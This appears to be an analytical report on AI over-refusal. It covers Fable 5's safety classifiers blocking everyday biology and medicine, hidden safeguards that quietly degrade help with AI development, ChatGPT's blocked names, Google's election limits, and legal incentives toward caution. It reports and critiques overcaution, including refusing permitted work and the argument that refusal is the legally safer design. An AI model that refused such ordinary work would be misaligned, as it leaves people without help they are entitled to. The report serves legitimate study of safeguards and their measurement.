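Anthropic built the prototype to withstand attackers and accepted a refusal rate that it calls impractically high. For the improved version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training text more and reset the thresholds. This version refused about one twenty-fifth as much traffic, and fewer of the attacks that Anthropic replayed against it succeeded. Both kinds of error fell, so the classifiers had become better at telling harmful from harmless text, not just more lenient. However, the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype, so the replayed attacks may overstate how well the improved version resists attack.

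Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The earlier figure is a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of real traffic that the new system flagged in a "shadow deployment", where it scored the traffic without acting on it. Averages like these can also hide frequent false alarms for a few users. Sharma and colleagues, for example, report that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

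The newer design sends all traffic through a first classifier that uses little compute and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. In an early version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. Only the second classifier can block a request, unlike in the two-filter product described earlier. A harmless request is therefore blocked only if it sets off both, so the first classifier can be oversensitive with little effect on users.

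Sharma and colleagues also compared classifiers of five sizes, trained with the same settings and the same amount of data. Studies of whole assistants have lacked this kind of controlled comparison by size. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, which means d' rose with size. Developers keep classifiers small to save money, so a classifier's weak understanding could make a product over-refuse even if the assistant itself understands requests very well.

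### Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 handled it instead. At launch, Anthropic said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. In August, it went further, saying it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

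Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the classifiers could still have blocked nearly all biology. If 3% of sessions touched on biology or chemistry and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall fallback rate would be only 3%, while a biology teacher would have nearly every session interrupted.

Many people saw the result as the model's own behavior. The day after the launch, The News International ran the headline *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), which attributed the refusals to Fable 5.

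### What outside testers found

An unsigned report from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a small test of these blocks. The testers took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and sent them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

| Subject | Blocked for Fable 5 | Blocked for Opus 4.8 |
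|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school math, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The report emphasizes that high-school biology fared worse than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). A safer conclusion is that the classifier treated school biology no more leniently than virology. None of the 45 questions in math, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

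Given Anthropic's statements, the blocks look more like a very broad rule working as intended than the "mis-fire" the report calls them. The test can't show whether the classifier couldn't tell giraffes from pathogens or Anthropic had trained it not to distinguish them.

A nurse who asked Fable 5 about paracetamol that month could easily have set off the classifier, since it blocked about half of the medical questions. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 would then have answered instead and probably given the dose.

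*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that professional evaluators encountered the same blocks on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, saw about 8% of the tasks in its main index go to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This is compatible with the 0 of 15 in computer security because the MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, which Anthropic lists as benign.

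Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers blocked, and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. The gap consists of blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

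### Whether the classifiers were responsible

The unsigned report attributes every block to the classifiers because Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. This comparison rules out some other explanations, such as a fault in the test program. But Opus 4.8 was trained differently from Fable 5, which could in principle have refused the questions by itself. The *RefusalBench* results showed that Claude models can differ widely in this respect.

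The form of the block is better evidence. When a model refuses, its reply arrives as ordinary text. Here the testers instead got an error message from Claude Code stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. In a response from an API (application programming interface, which lets customers' own software use the model), a field called the stop reason records why the text ended. It can also identify a classifier block if the developer reserves a value for one. An answer that breaks off halfway suggests an output or exchange classifier, since these can stop the assistant mid-sentence.

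Testers have to check the logs as well as the answers, however. According to The Batch, Claude Code handed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event. The unsigned test got hard errors from the same tool, perhaps because of its version or settings. If some requests switched to Opus 4.8 without an error, the testers would have counted them as answered, and the figure of 43 would be too low.

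Anthropic's statements support the same conclusion as the error messages. The company described the broad biology block on launch day, before users had complained about it, so it did not invent the explanation later as an excuse.

The cleanest test would compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which runs the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. If Mythos 5 answered a question that Fable 5 blocked under the same system prompt, the safeguards would have to be the cause. But the comparison works only if Anthropic has lifted the safeguard that blocked the question. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity restrictions for the first Mythos 5 users, so a biology classifier could still have blocked a question about giraffes. Testing that question would require a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off, which Anthropic planned to give to a small number of researchers. Independent evaluators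 had no access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 came out.

Even without that comparison, the error messages and Anthropic's statements leave little doubt that the classifiers were the immediate cause. The underlying cause was the decision to release the model before Anthropic had a more precise classifier.

### Changing the classifier and keeping the model

A developer can also isolate a classifier by replacing it without changing the model, and Anthropic did this several times in 2026. At the end of June, it added a cybersecurity classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic said that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

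Some users then concluded that Fable 5 itself had got worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is a blogger's secondhand account, and outsiders can't inspect the weights, so the group presumably relied on logs and on scores from tasks that Fable 5 had completed itself. Still, the episode shows how easily people can mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the model.

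In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic reported no change to Fable 5 itself, so the drop is strong evidence that the classifier had caused most of the blocks on everyday biology.

We can't calculate from this figure how much better the classifier became at recognizing harm. Suppose the launch version flagged 95% of everyday biology questions and 99.9% of dangerous ones, for a d' of 1.4. An 85% cut would reduce flags on everyday questions to about 14%. If the new version still caught 99% of dangerous questions, its d' would be 3.4. If Anthropic had only relaxed the cutoff, the classifier would now catch about 65% of them. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research,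 which suggests a real improvement, but it gave no rate.

After the update, everyday health questions and more clinical work should get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which is now Opus 5. The nurse's question about how much paracetamol is too much should count as clinical, though it is close to toxicology.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with new cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, and also describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. The two measures can differ because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop also comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. A classifier can block less after such a change without getting better at recognizing harm.

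In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, yet its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Better classification, the looser rules, or both could explain the drop. The Fable 5.1 classifiers are still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also published a comparison between two versions of the same model. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. Opus 4.8 took over the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged, which probably explains at least part of the gap. But Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for a related science test, and if Terminal-Bench 4.0 is as noisy, the 5.1-point gap could be due to chance.

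A difference in scores is also a poor measure of how many tasks were needlessly blocked, because the fallback model solves some of the flagged tasks. If Mythos 5.1 could solve 60% of the flagged tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 30%, the classifiers would have to flag 17% of all tasks to produce that gap. With the logs, researchers could count the flagged tasks directly.

The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. Someone with access to both can repeat the comparison on any request that Fable 5.2 blocks, as long as their version of Mythos lifts the relevant safeguard.

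### Safeguards that leave no trace

For the first two days after Fable 5's launch, users had almost no way to identify one of its safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) quotes a passage from the system card about requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building a pretraining pipeline. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at such work by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's hidden states or fine-tuning a small part of its weights. Anthropic would not notify the user or switch to another model.

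Suppose a researcher asked for help with a pretraining pipeline during those two days and got a vague answer. The model might have lacked the knowledge, held back because of its training, or been under one of these hidden restrictions. The restrictions produced no error message or fallback that would have revealed them. The researcher could have tried equally hard questions from another field, but a model can be worse at one subject for reasons unrelated to any restriction. Steering and fine-tuning also act inside the model, so the researcher could not cleanly attribute the vague answer to either the model or a filter.

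Interconnects objected that Anthropic was misleading its users. By June 11, Anthropic had switched to a classifier for these requests, as it had for the other topics.

Complaints about chat apps often have the same weakness, even when the developer isn't hiding anything. A screenshot of a refusal may not show whether the model wrote it or the app inserted it after a filter blocked the answer.

### Filters that customers can adjust

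Developers who use a model through an API can sometimes control how the system around it handles a request. In Anthropic's API, a prompt that Fable 5's classifiers flag gets no answer unless the customer has turned on the fallback. Testers can leave the fallback off to see every block, then turn it on to see how much help a user would still get. Neither setting changes which prompts the classifiers flag, so this test can't show how Fable 5 would have answered them.

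A filter with adjustable strictness would show that. The tester sends the same requests to the same model repeatedly, changing only the filter's threshold between runs. The table gives the results we would expect from a filter with a d' of 2.

| Setting | c | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1 | 50% | 98% |
| Medium | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Lenient | 1 | 2% | 50% |

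The filter separates harmful from harmless content equally well in all three rows, but a tester who saw only the strict setting might wrongly conclude that it separates them poorly. Testing several settings also lets the tester check whether the assumption of equal bell curves holds for the filter.

Turning the filter off, where the developer allows it, can reveal a second cause. An input classifier may stop the nurse's question before the model sees it, so the tester can't tell whether the model would also have refused. If the refusal continues with the filter off, the cause may be the model, its system prompt, or another filter that customers can't control. If the API answers "4 grams" at every filter setting but the app built on the same model still refuses, the tester should look at what the app adds, such as its own system prompt or an extra filter.

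## Evidence on legal and commercial incentives

If a filter blocks the nurse's question, someone at the company installed it and decided how strict to make it. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but outsiders rarely see how companies make such choices. The evidence comes mostly from court filings, news reports and public statements, so it is weaker than the experimental evidence on training examples and rewards.

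### Who pays for each mistake

American courts hold people responsible for harm they cause far more readily than for help they fail to give. If an assistant gives a wrong dose and a patient dies, the family can sue the developer, but a nurse it refuses to answer loses a few minutes and seldom has a legal claim. OpenAI used a similar argument when it told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what a gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

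The cost threshold described earlier compares the full harm of a bad answer, L, with the full harm of a needless refusal, B. A company that cared only about its own losses would count just the part of each that it pays for. If it pays a share a of L and a share b of B, it does better by refusing when:

p > bB / (bB + aL)

Suppose L = 99B, so the threshold is 1% when the company bears equal shares of the two harms. If it instead bears 20% of the harm from bad answers but only 2% of the harm from needless refusals, its threshold drops to 0.1%, and it will refuse many requests that are worth answering.

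The shares could also be reversed. Injured users may never sue, courts may side with the developer, and users who are tired of refusals may cancel their subscriptions. If a company paid for 2% of the harm from bad answers and 20% of the harm from refusals, self-interest would lead it to make a reckless assistant, one that answered requests with up to about a 9% probability of harm.

Courts have not settled how much of the harm developers must pay for. Volokh (*Large Libel Models?*, 2023) argues that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't cover text that a company's own program composes. Volokh also argues that a developer is in a worse legal position once someone notifies it of a specific false statement, and may then have to block that statement.

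In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. The ruling gives companies a reason to add warnings even when they don't help the user, since warnings are easy to add and may help in court.

### What defensive medicine suggests

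Doctors face a similar imbalance. In a survey of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine (Studdert et al., 2005). Most ordered extra tests or referred patients to other doctors, which resembles an assistant sending the nurse elsewhere. Another form of defensive medicine is closer to refusing: 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures.

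Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimated how much the fear of lawsuits changes treatment, which a survey can't show. They compared active-duty patients in American military hospitals, who could not sue over their care, with family members treated in the same hospitals, who could. They also used base closures, which forced some patients to move to civilian hospitals. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on any measured outcome.

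The hospital study is good evidence that liability can make professionals overcautious, but its 5% figure doesn't apply to chatbots. The effect could be smaller for chatbots because American doctors often get paid for the extra test, whereas a refusal earns a developer nothing. It could also be larger, because a doctor decides patient by patient, while a developer's single setting applies to every user. The study's design is more useful here than its result, because it compared patients who could sue with patients who couldn't at the same hospitals. No published study seems to make the same comparison for chatbots.

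### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead stopped with an error message. They soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza (Willison, 2024).

Many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, objected to false claims about him in March 2023 and later settled with OpenAI. Turley, a law professor quoted by 404 Media, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza was then a member of the Italian data protection authority, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so OpenAI may have been concerned about regulators as well as lawsuits.

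OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* found that the name soon worked again. OpenAI's explanation covers only one of the six names.

The block affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API, as Willison pointed out, so something in the apps must have caused it. The apps' system prompt is an unlikely cause, because the same kind of error appeared whatever the user asked. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Ars Technica attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it.

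This safety rule was far too literal. It was presumably meant to protect particular people from false claims, but the filter matched only their names, so a user who wanted help with a wedding speech for a different David Mayer would have got the same error.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked the names to avoid nuisance legal threats. In a comment on that article, Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, dates the filter to April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and says it exists to stop ChatGPT from inventing false information about people. Both explanations could be right, but two details favor the legal one. ChatGPT could have invented an accusation against almost any law professor, yet the list disproportionately included people who had complained. OpenAI also left the API unfiltered, although software built on it could have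 repeated the same falsehoods. This makes more sense if OpenAI mainly wanted to limit its own legal exposure, because its business customers accept some responsibility for how they use the output.

Neither detail is conclusive. A company with no fear of courts might also start with the errors people report, and might fix the app first because more people use it. The two motives are hard to separate because, on Volokh's argument, a complaint that alerts the company to a harm also raises its legal risk. Still, the choice of names and the date of the filter make this case the best evidence for the liability explanation. But it involves only a handful of names and is little help in judging whether lawyers also influence answers about drug doses.

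### Google's limits on election answers

In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) and its AI search would answer. Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* says it did this "out of an abundance of caution". In March 2024, TechCrunch reported that the limits already applied in the United States and were spreading to every market with an upcoming election. Google later extended the limits to other products, including the AI summaries in its search results.

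These limits also affected questions that had little to do with voting. When a user asked who Donald Trump was, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer, according to a March 2024 news report in the AI Incident Database.

Liability doesn't explain this policy well. A voter who got the wrong polling hours from a chatbot would struggle to win damages. Google's competitors also faced the same American courts, yet by March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their models to handle political questions that Gemini still avoided, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025). Reputation more plausibly explains the difference, since Google also had its search business to protect.

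Google has since removed at least some of the limits. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a quick test in June in which Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, responded to election questions. The default search page still left out AI content. In September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google was adding official voting information and live results to Gemini and AI Mode. But a day later, the Brazilian article *Eleições 2026* (Jornal Já, 2026) reported that Google was blocking Gemini's election answers worldwide as a precaution. The article may describe an old policy, or Google may have kept the limits in Brazil, which voted in October.

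More accurate answers could explain why Google relaxed the rule. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested how well ChatGPT and Google's AI answered voters' questions. CyberScoop reports that in 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors, and that in 2026 the researchers found none in three states. If errors become less likely, a company has reason to answer more questions even if it fears their consequences just as much. But ChatGPT had the higher error rate in 2025 and its developer was already more permissive, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference between the companies.

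ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of queries about primaries for governor. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Google may have relaxed its limits partly because competitors were answering these questions anyway.

### A question that one country couldn't get answered

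In late October 2026, days before the American midterm elections, Google's AI Mode refused to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred them to the Federal Election Commission for 2020, Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. Katz (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that on the same day, the separate Gemini app named Biden and gave the vote totals.

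Whether Google's AI Mode answered also depended on the user's apparent location. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests in which journalists who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada got a direct answer. One writer in Britain got the answer "Biden" until she switched her connection to the United States.

These tests ask the same product the same question and change only the country, which is roughly how we would test for the effect of legal exposure. However, it is hard to imagine anyone successfully suing a company for saying that Biden won. Political pressure is a more plausible explanation, because Trump disputes the result and had boasted that month about Google's eagerness to please him.

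Google blamed a "technical gap". It said AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news coverage or Associated Press results, and answers about older elections against historical records, but that this process had failed for 2020. The 2022 Senate races had the same problem, which is harder to explain as a favor to Trump. A company trying to please the president would also have little reason to let its Gemini app keep naming Biden. Google didn't explain why the question worked when asked from Canada, but it may have run the check only for American users.

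A technical failure seems more likely than political pressure, though Molloy is right that nobody outside Google can confirm this. Molloy's best guess is that AI Mode couldn't complete its check, so it told users to look up the answer themselves. If so, a safeguard failed, and someone had decided that it should deflect the question when that happened.

The episode also shows that a needless refusal can harm a company even without a lawsuit. AI Mode was naming Biden again about 19 hours after the first screenshot appeared online. A nurse who can't get dosage information in a private conversation can't apply that kind of pressure.

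### Mental health and Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that they alleged ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach", and describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. Among other remedies, the family wanted ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Applied literally, such a rule could cut off a nurse who asked how much paracetamol is dangerous.

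Seven weeks after the family sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). He added that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025).

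Altman's statement is strong evidence that some of ChatGPT's caution came from a deliberate policy and affected people it wasn't meant for. It resembles what Anthropic said about Fable 5's broad launch settings. But Altman doesn't mention lawsuits in the quoted remarks, and a company might be careful because it feared a verdict, bad headlines or new laws, or because it wanted to prevent more deaths. He also doesn't say when the restrictions began, so the restrictions could have predated the Raines' lawsuit.

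In the same post, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases, saying it now had better tools and had reduced the serious problems. He also planned to allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI was defending the Raine case at the time, and Axios reports that a senator was circulating a bill to ban AI companions for minors. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity evidently didn't stop the company from announcing looser rules.

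### What the courts have decided since

The risk of being sued has grown, but courts have said little about who would win. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so the case ended without a verdict.

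In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt another lawsuit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had argued that the case overlapped with one in a California state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but the judge thought the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling therefore didn't decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

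OpenAI's defense in the Raine case cites misuse of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Families in San Francisco do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

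Two other lawsuits are closer to the nurse's question. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was effectively practicing medicine without a license. In both cases, telling the user to see a doctor would have been safer for the patient and for OpenAI. A lawyer who read these complaints might well want more referrals on every medication question, including the nurse's.

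### Pressure to loosen the rules

The Raines' own lawyers supply some of the best evidence against the liability explanation. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged and compete with Google. The table combines this account with the one in Ostrovsky (2025), *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*.

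| Date of OpenAI's guidelines | Instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Don't change or quit the conversation, and don't encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations; self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains |

We wouldn't expect these changes if fear of liability kept OpenAI's rules strict. The first change is weaker evidence because it came before families had started suing chatbot companies over suicides, so OpenAI may not have seen much legal risk. But the February 2025 change came four months after the lawsuit against Character.AI.

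The lawyers' explanation is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI might instead have changed the rule to fix over-literal behavior. A flat refusal can be a poor response to someone who confides suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic was already trying to train similar replies out of its models in 2022. Guidelines also describe how a company wants its model to behave, so they don't show how often ChatGPT refused before and after each change.

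If the Raines win on this argument, developers could conclude that replacing a blunt rule with a more flexible one is legally dangerous. A flexible rule requires judgment that a jury can criticize, whereas a refusal is easy to defend.

Political pressure can also discourage refusals. Bernard notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias, both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against their models. Companies accused of bias against conservatives have a reason to avoid such refusals, even if their lawyers favor caution on other subjects.

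### Four motives for the same caution

A developer may be cautious because it worries about legal liability, its reputation or regulators, or because its staff want to prevent harm. A statement that the company was "being careful" fits all of these motives. But the motives should differ in where they produce the most caution and in what would change it.

| Motive | Where caution should be greatest | What should change it |
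|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Where injured people can sue and win | A ruling or law that changes who can sue |
| Reputation | Where a bad answer would make headlines | Press attention, even without a legal claim |
| Regulation | Where an authority can fine or block the product | A new rule in one country |
| Concern about harm | Where people would suffer most, whoever pays | New evidence about the harm |

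The blocked names fit the first row best, though regulation may explain why Scorza was included. Google's election limits fit reputation better than liability, though Google may also have wanted to protect voters from mistakes. The mental-health restrictions fit every row, because a death can bring a lawsuit, headlines and a proposed law within a few months. It is also the outcome a conscientious employee would most want to prevent.

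### Audits around a legal event

Researchers could separate liability from the other motives by testing the same product repeatedly before and after a legal event. They would need two sets of harmless questions, one on the subject of the event and one on a subject it doesn't affect. The second set shows how much refusals would have changed anyway, for instance because of a routine update:

effect = change on the affected subject − change on the other subject

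Suppose refusals of harmless dosing questions rise from 4% to 12% after a ruling on medical advice, while refusals of harmless chemistry questions rise from 5% to 7%. The ruling's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. Researchers would need about 560 independent questions on each subject in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Asking the same questions in both rounds should reduce that number.

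The choice of event matters more than the number of questions. The epilepsy lawsuit would be a poor choice because it also publicized a death and made OpenAI aware of a harm, so a rise in refusals could reflect any of the four motives. A ruling on whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers would be better because it would change the legal risk without revealing any new danger. Even a ruling could attract press attention, so researchers should compare the product with one from a country where the ruling does not apply.

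Researchers should also use the API to test a dated version of the model, which should stay the same over time. If that version answers as before but the app has become stricter, the developer has probably changed the app's filter, its system prompt or the model behind it. If the API also becomes stricter, the change is probably in a safeguard that covers both. Either result identifies the immediate cause, and the timing of the change is then the evidence about the underlying cause, such as legal or commercial pressure.

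### China's two-sided test

The law in most countries gives developers little reason to worry about refusing too much, but China's rules limit how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which required a provider to write at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. On samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

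A developer can't meet both quotas just by moving the cutoff. Refusing exactly 95% of the harmful questions and 5% of the harmless ones requires a d' of 3.3. A model with a d' of 2.4, about the average in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts, would have to refuse more than a fifth of the harmless questions to refuse 95% of the harmful ones. The developer therefore has to make the two sets easier to tell apart, either by improving the model or by writing easier questions. Providers write the questions themselves, so writing easier ones is tempting.

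The set of harmless questions must cover subjects including Chinese history and culture and personal characteristics such as gender and occupation. Researchers could use this requirement to test whether developers over-refuse because they face no penalty for it. If so, Chinese services should refuse harmless questions less often on these subjects than on equally sensitive subjects that aren't required. But a low refusal rate on the required subjects might only mean that the developer had trained the model on similar questions. Researchers would have to write new questions and check whether the refusal rate stayed low.

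### The same model under different legal conditions

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model themselves and ask it and the developer's hosted service the same questions. If only the hosted service refuses the nurse, the refusal comes from something the developer added to that service. As with the blocked names, this test would not show why the company added it.

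Many companies in different countries may host the same published model, and each chooses its own filters, so comparing them would reveal more about their motives. If hosts were consistently stricter where injured users can sue more easily, liability would be a plausible reason. But their customers might also differ, and a host that mainly serves schools could have strict filters for reasons unrelated to the local courts.

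Some developers also loosen their safeguards for users they have checked. OpenAI planned to do this for verified adults, and Anthropic does it in the versions of Mythos it gives to selected customers. But if an access program uses a different model from the ordinary product, we can't attribute a difference in refusals to the safeguards. This may be a problem with Google's Fairwind program, which gives election officials and campaigns access to an advanced cybersecurity model, and with OpenAI's program, which offers makers of voting systems early access to models specialized for that work.

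Even when the model is the same, verification changes two things. A company that knows the user is a nurse has better evidence that the question is harmless, so it would have reason to relax its restrictions even if nobody could sue. Verified users may also have to sign an agreement that makes them responsible for what they do with the answers, which reduces the company's legal risk.

A developer could test whether its restrictions reflect uncertainty about users or fear of lawsuits by offering the same model to three groups. The first would prove that they were nurses but sign nothing, the second would accept legal responsibility without proving anything, and the third would do neither. If the developer allowed the paracetamol dose only for the verified nurses, it would be responding to better information about the user. If an anonymous user's signature were enough, the developer's main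 concern would have been lawsuits.

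## How to trace a particular failure to its cause

Some checks on a refusal take a minute and others require a training run, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop once the cause is clear.

### Record the exact response

A tester should save the full response, the date, the platform and the model's exact name. On Anthropic's API, the form of the response usually shows which component refused. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block has the stop reason "refusal", an input that fails validation produces a 400 error, and the model's own refusal is ordinary text. A classifier block counts as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

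The stop reason may not show whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself refused. An apparently older billing guide from Anthropic lists both under the same stop reason. Testers should therefore also save the category field, which names the policy area behind a block, such as biology. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that some classifier blocks fit no named category, so an empty field doesn't prove that the model refused. Other companies use different signals. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a 400 error can mean that a safety filter blocked the request.

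In Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5, an input classifier stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts and the model itself refused 790. On the hard harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Someone who recorded only whether an answer arrived would report an over-refusal rate of 23.6% and might attribute all of it to the model.

If the response is ordinary text, the tester should record how much help it gives. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses four levels: none, an alternative, partial and full. Sending the nurse to a doctor would probably count as an alternative, while giving the 4-gram limit would count as full, even with several warnings.

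### Repeat the request

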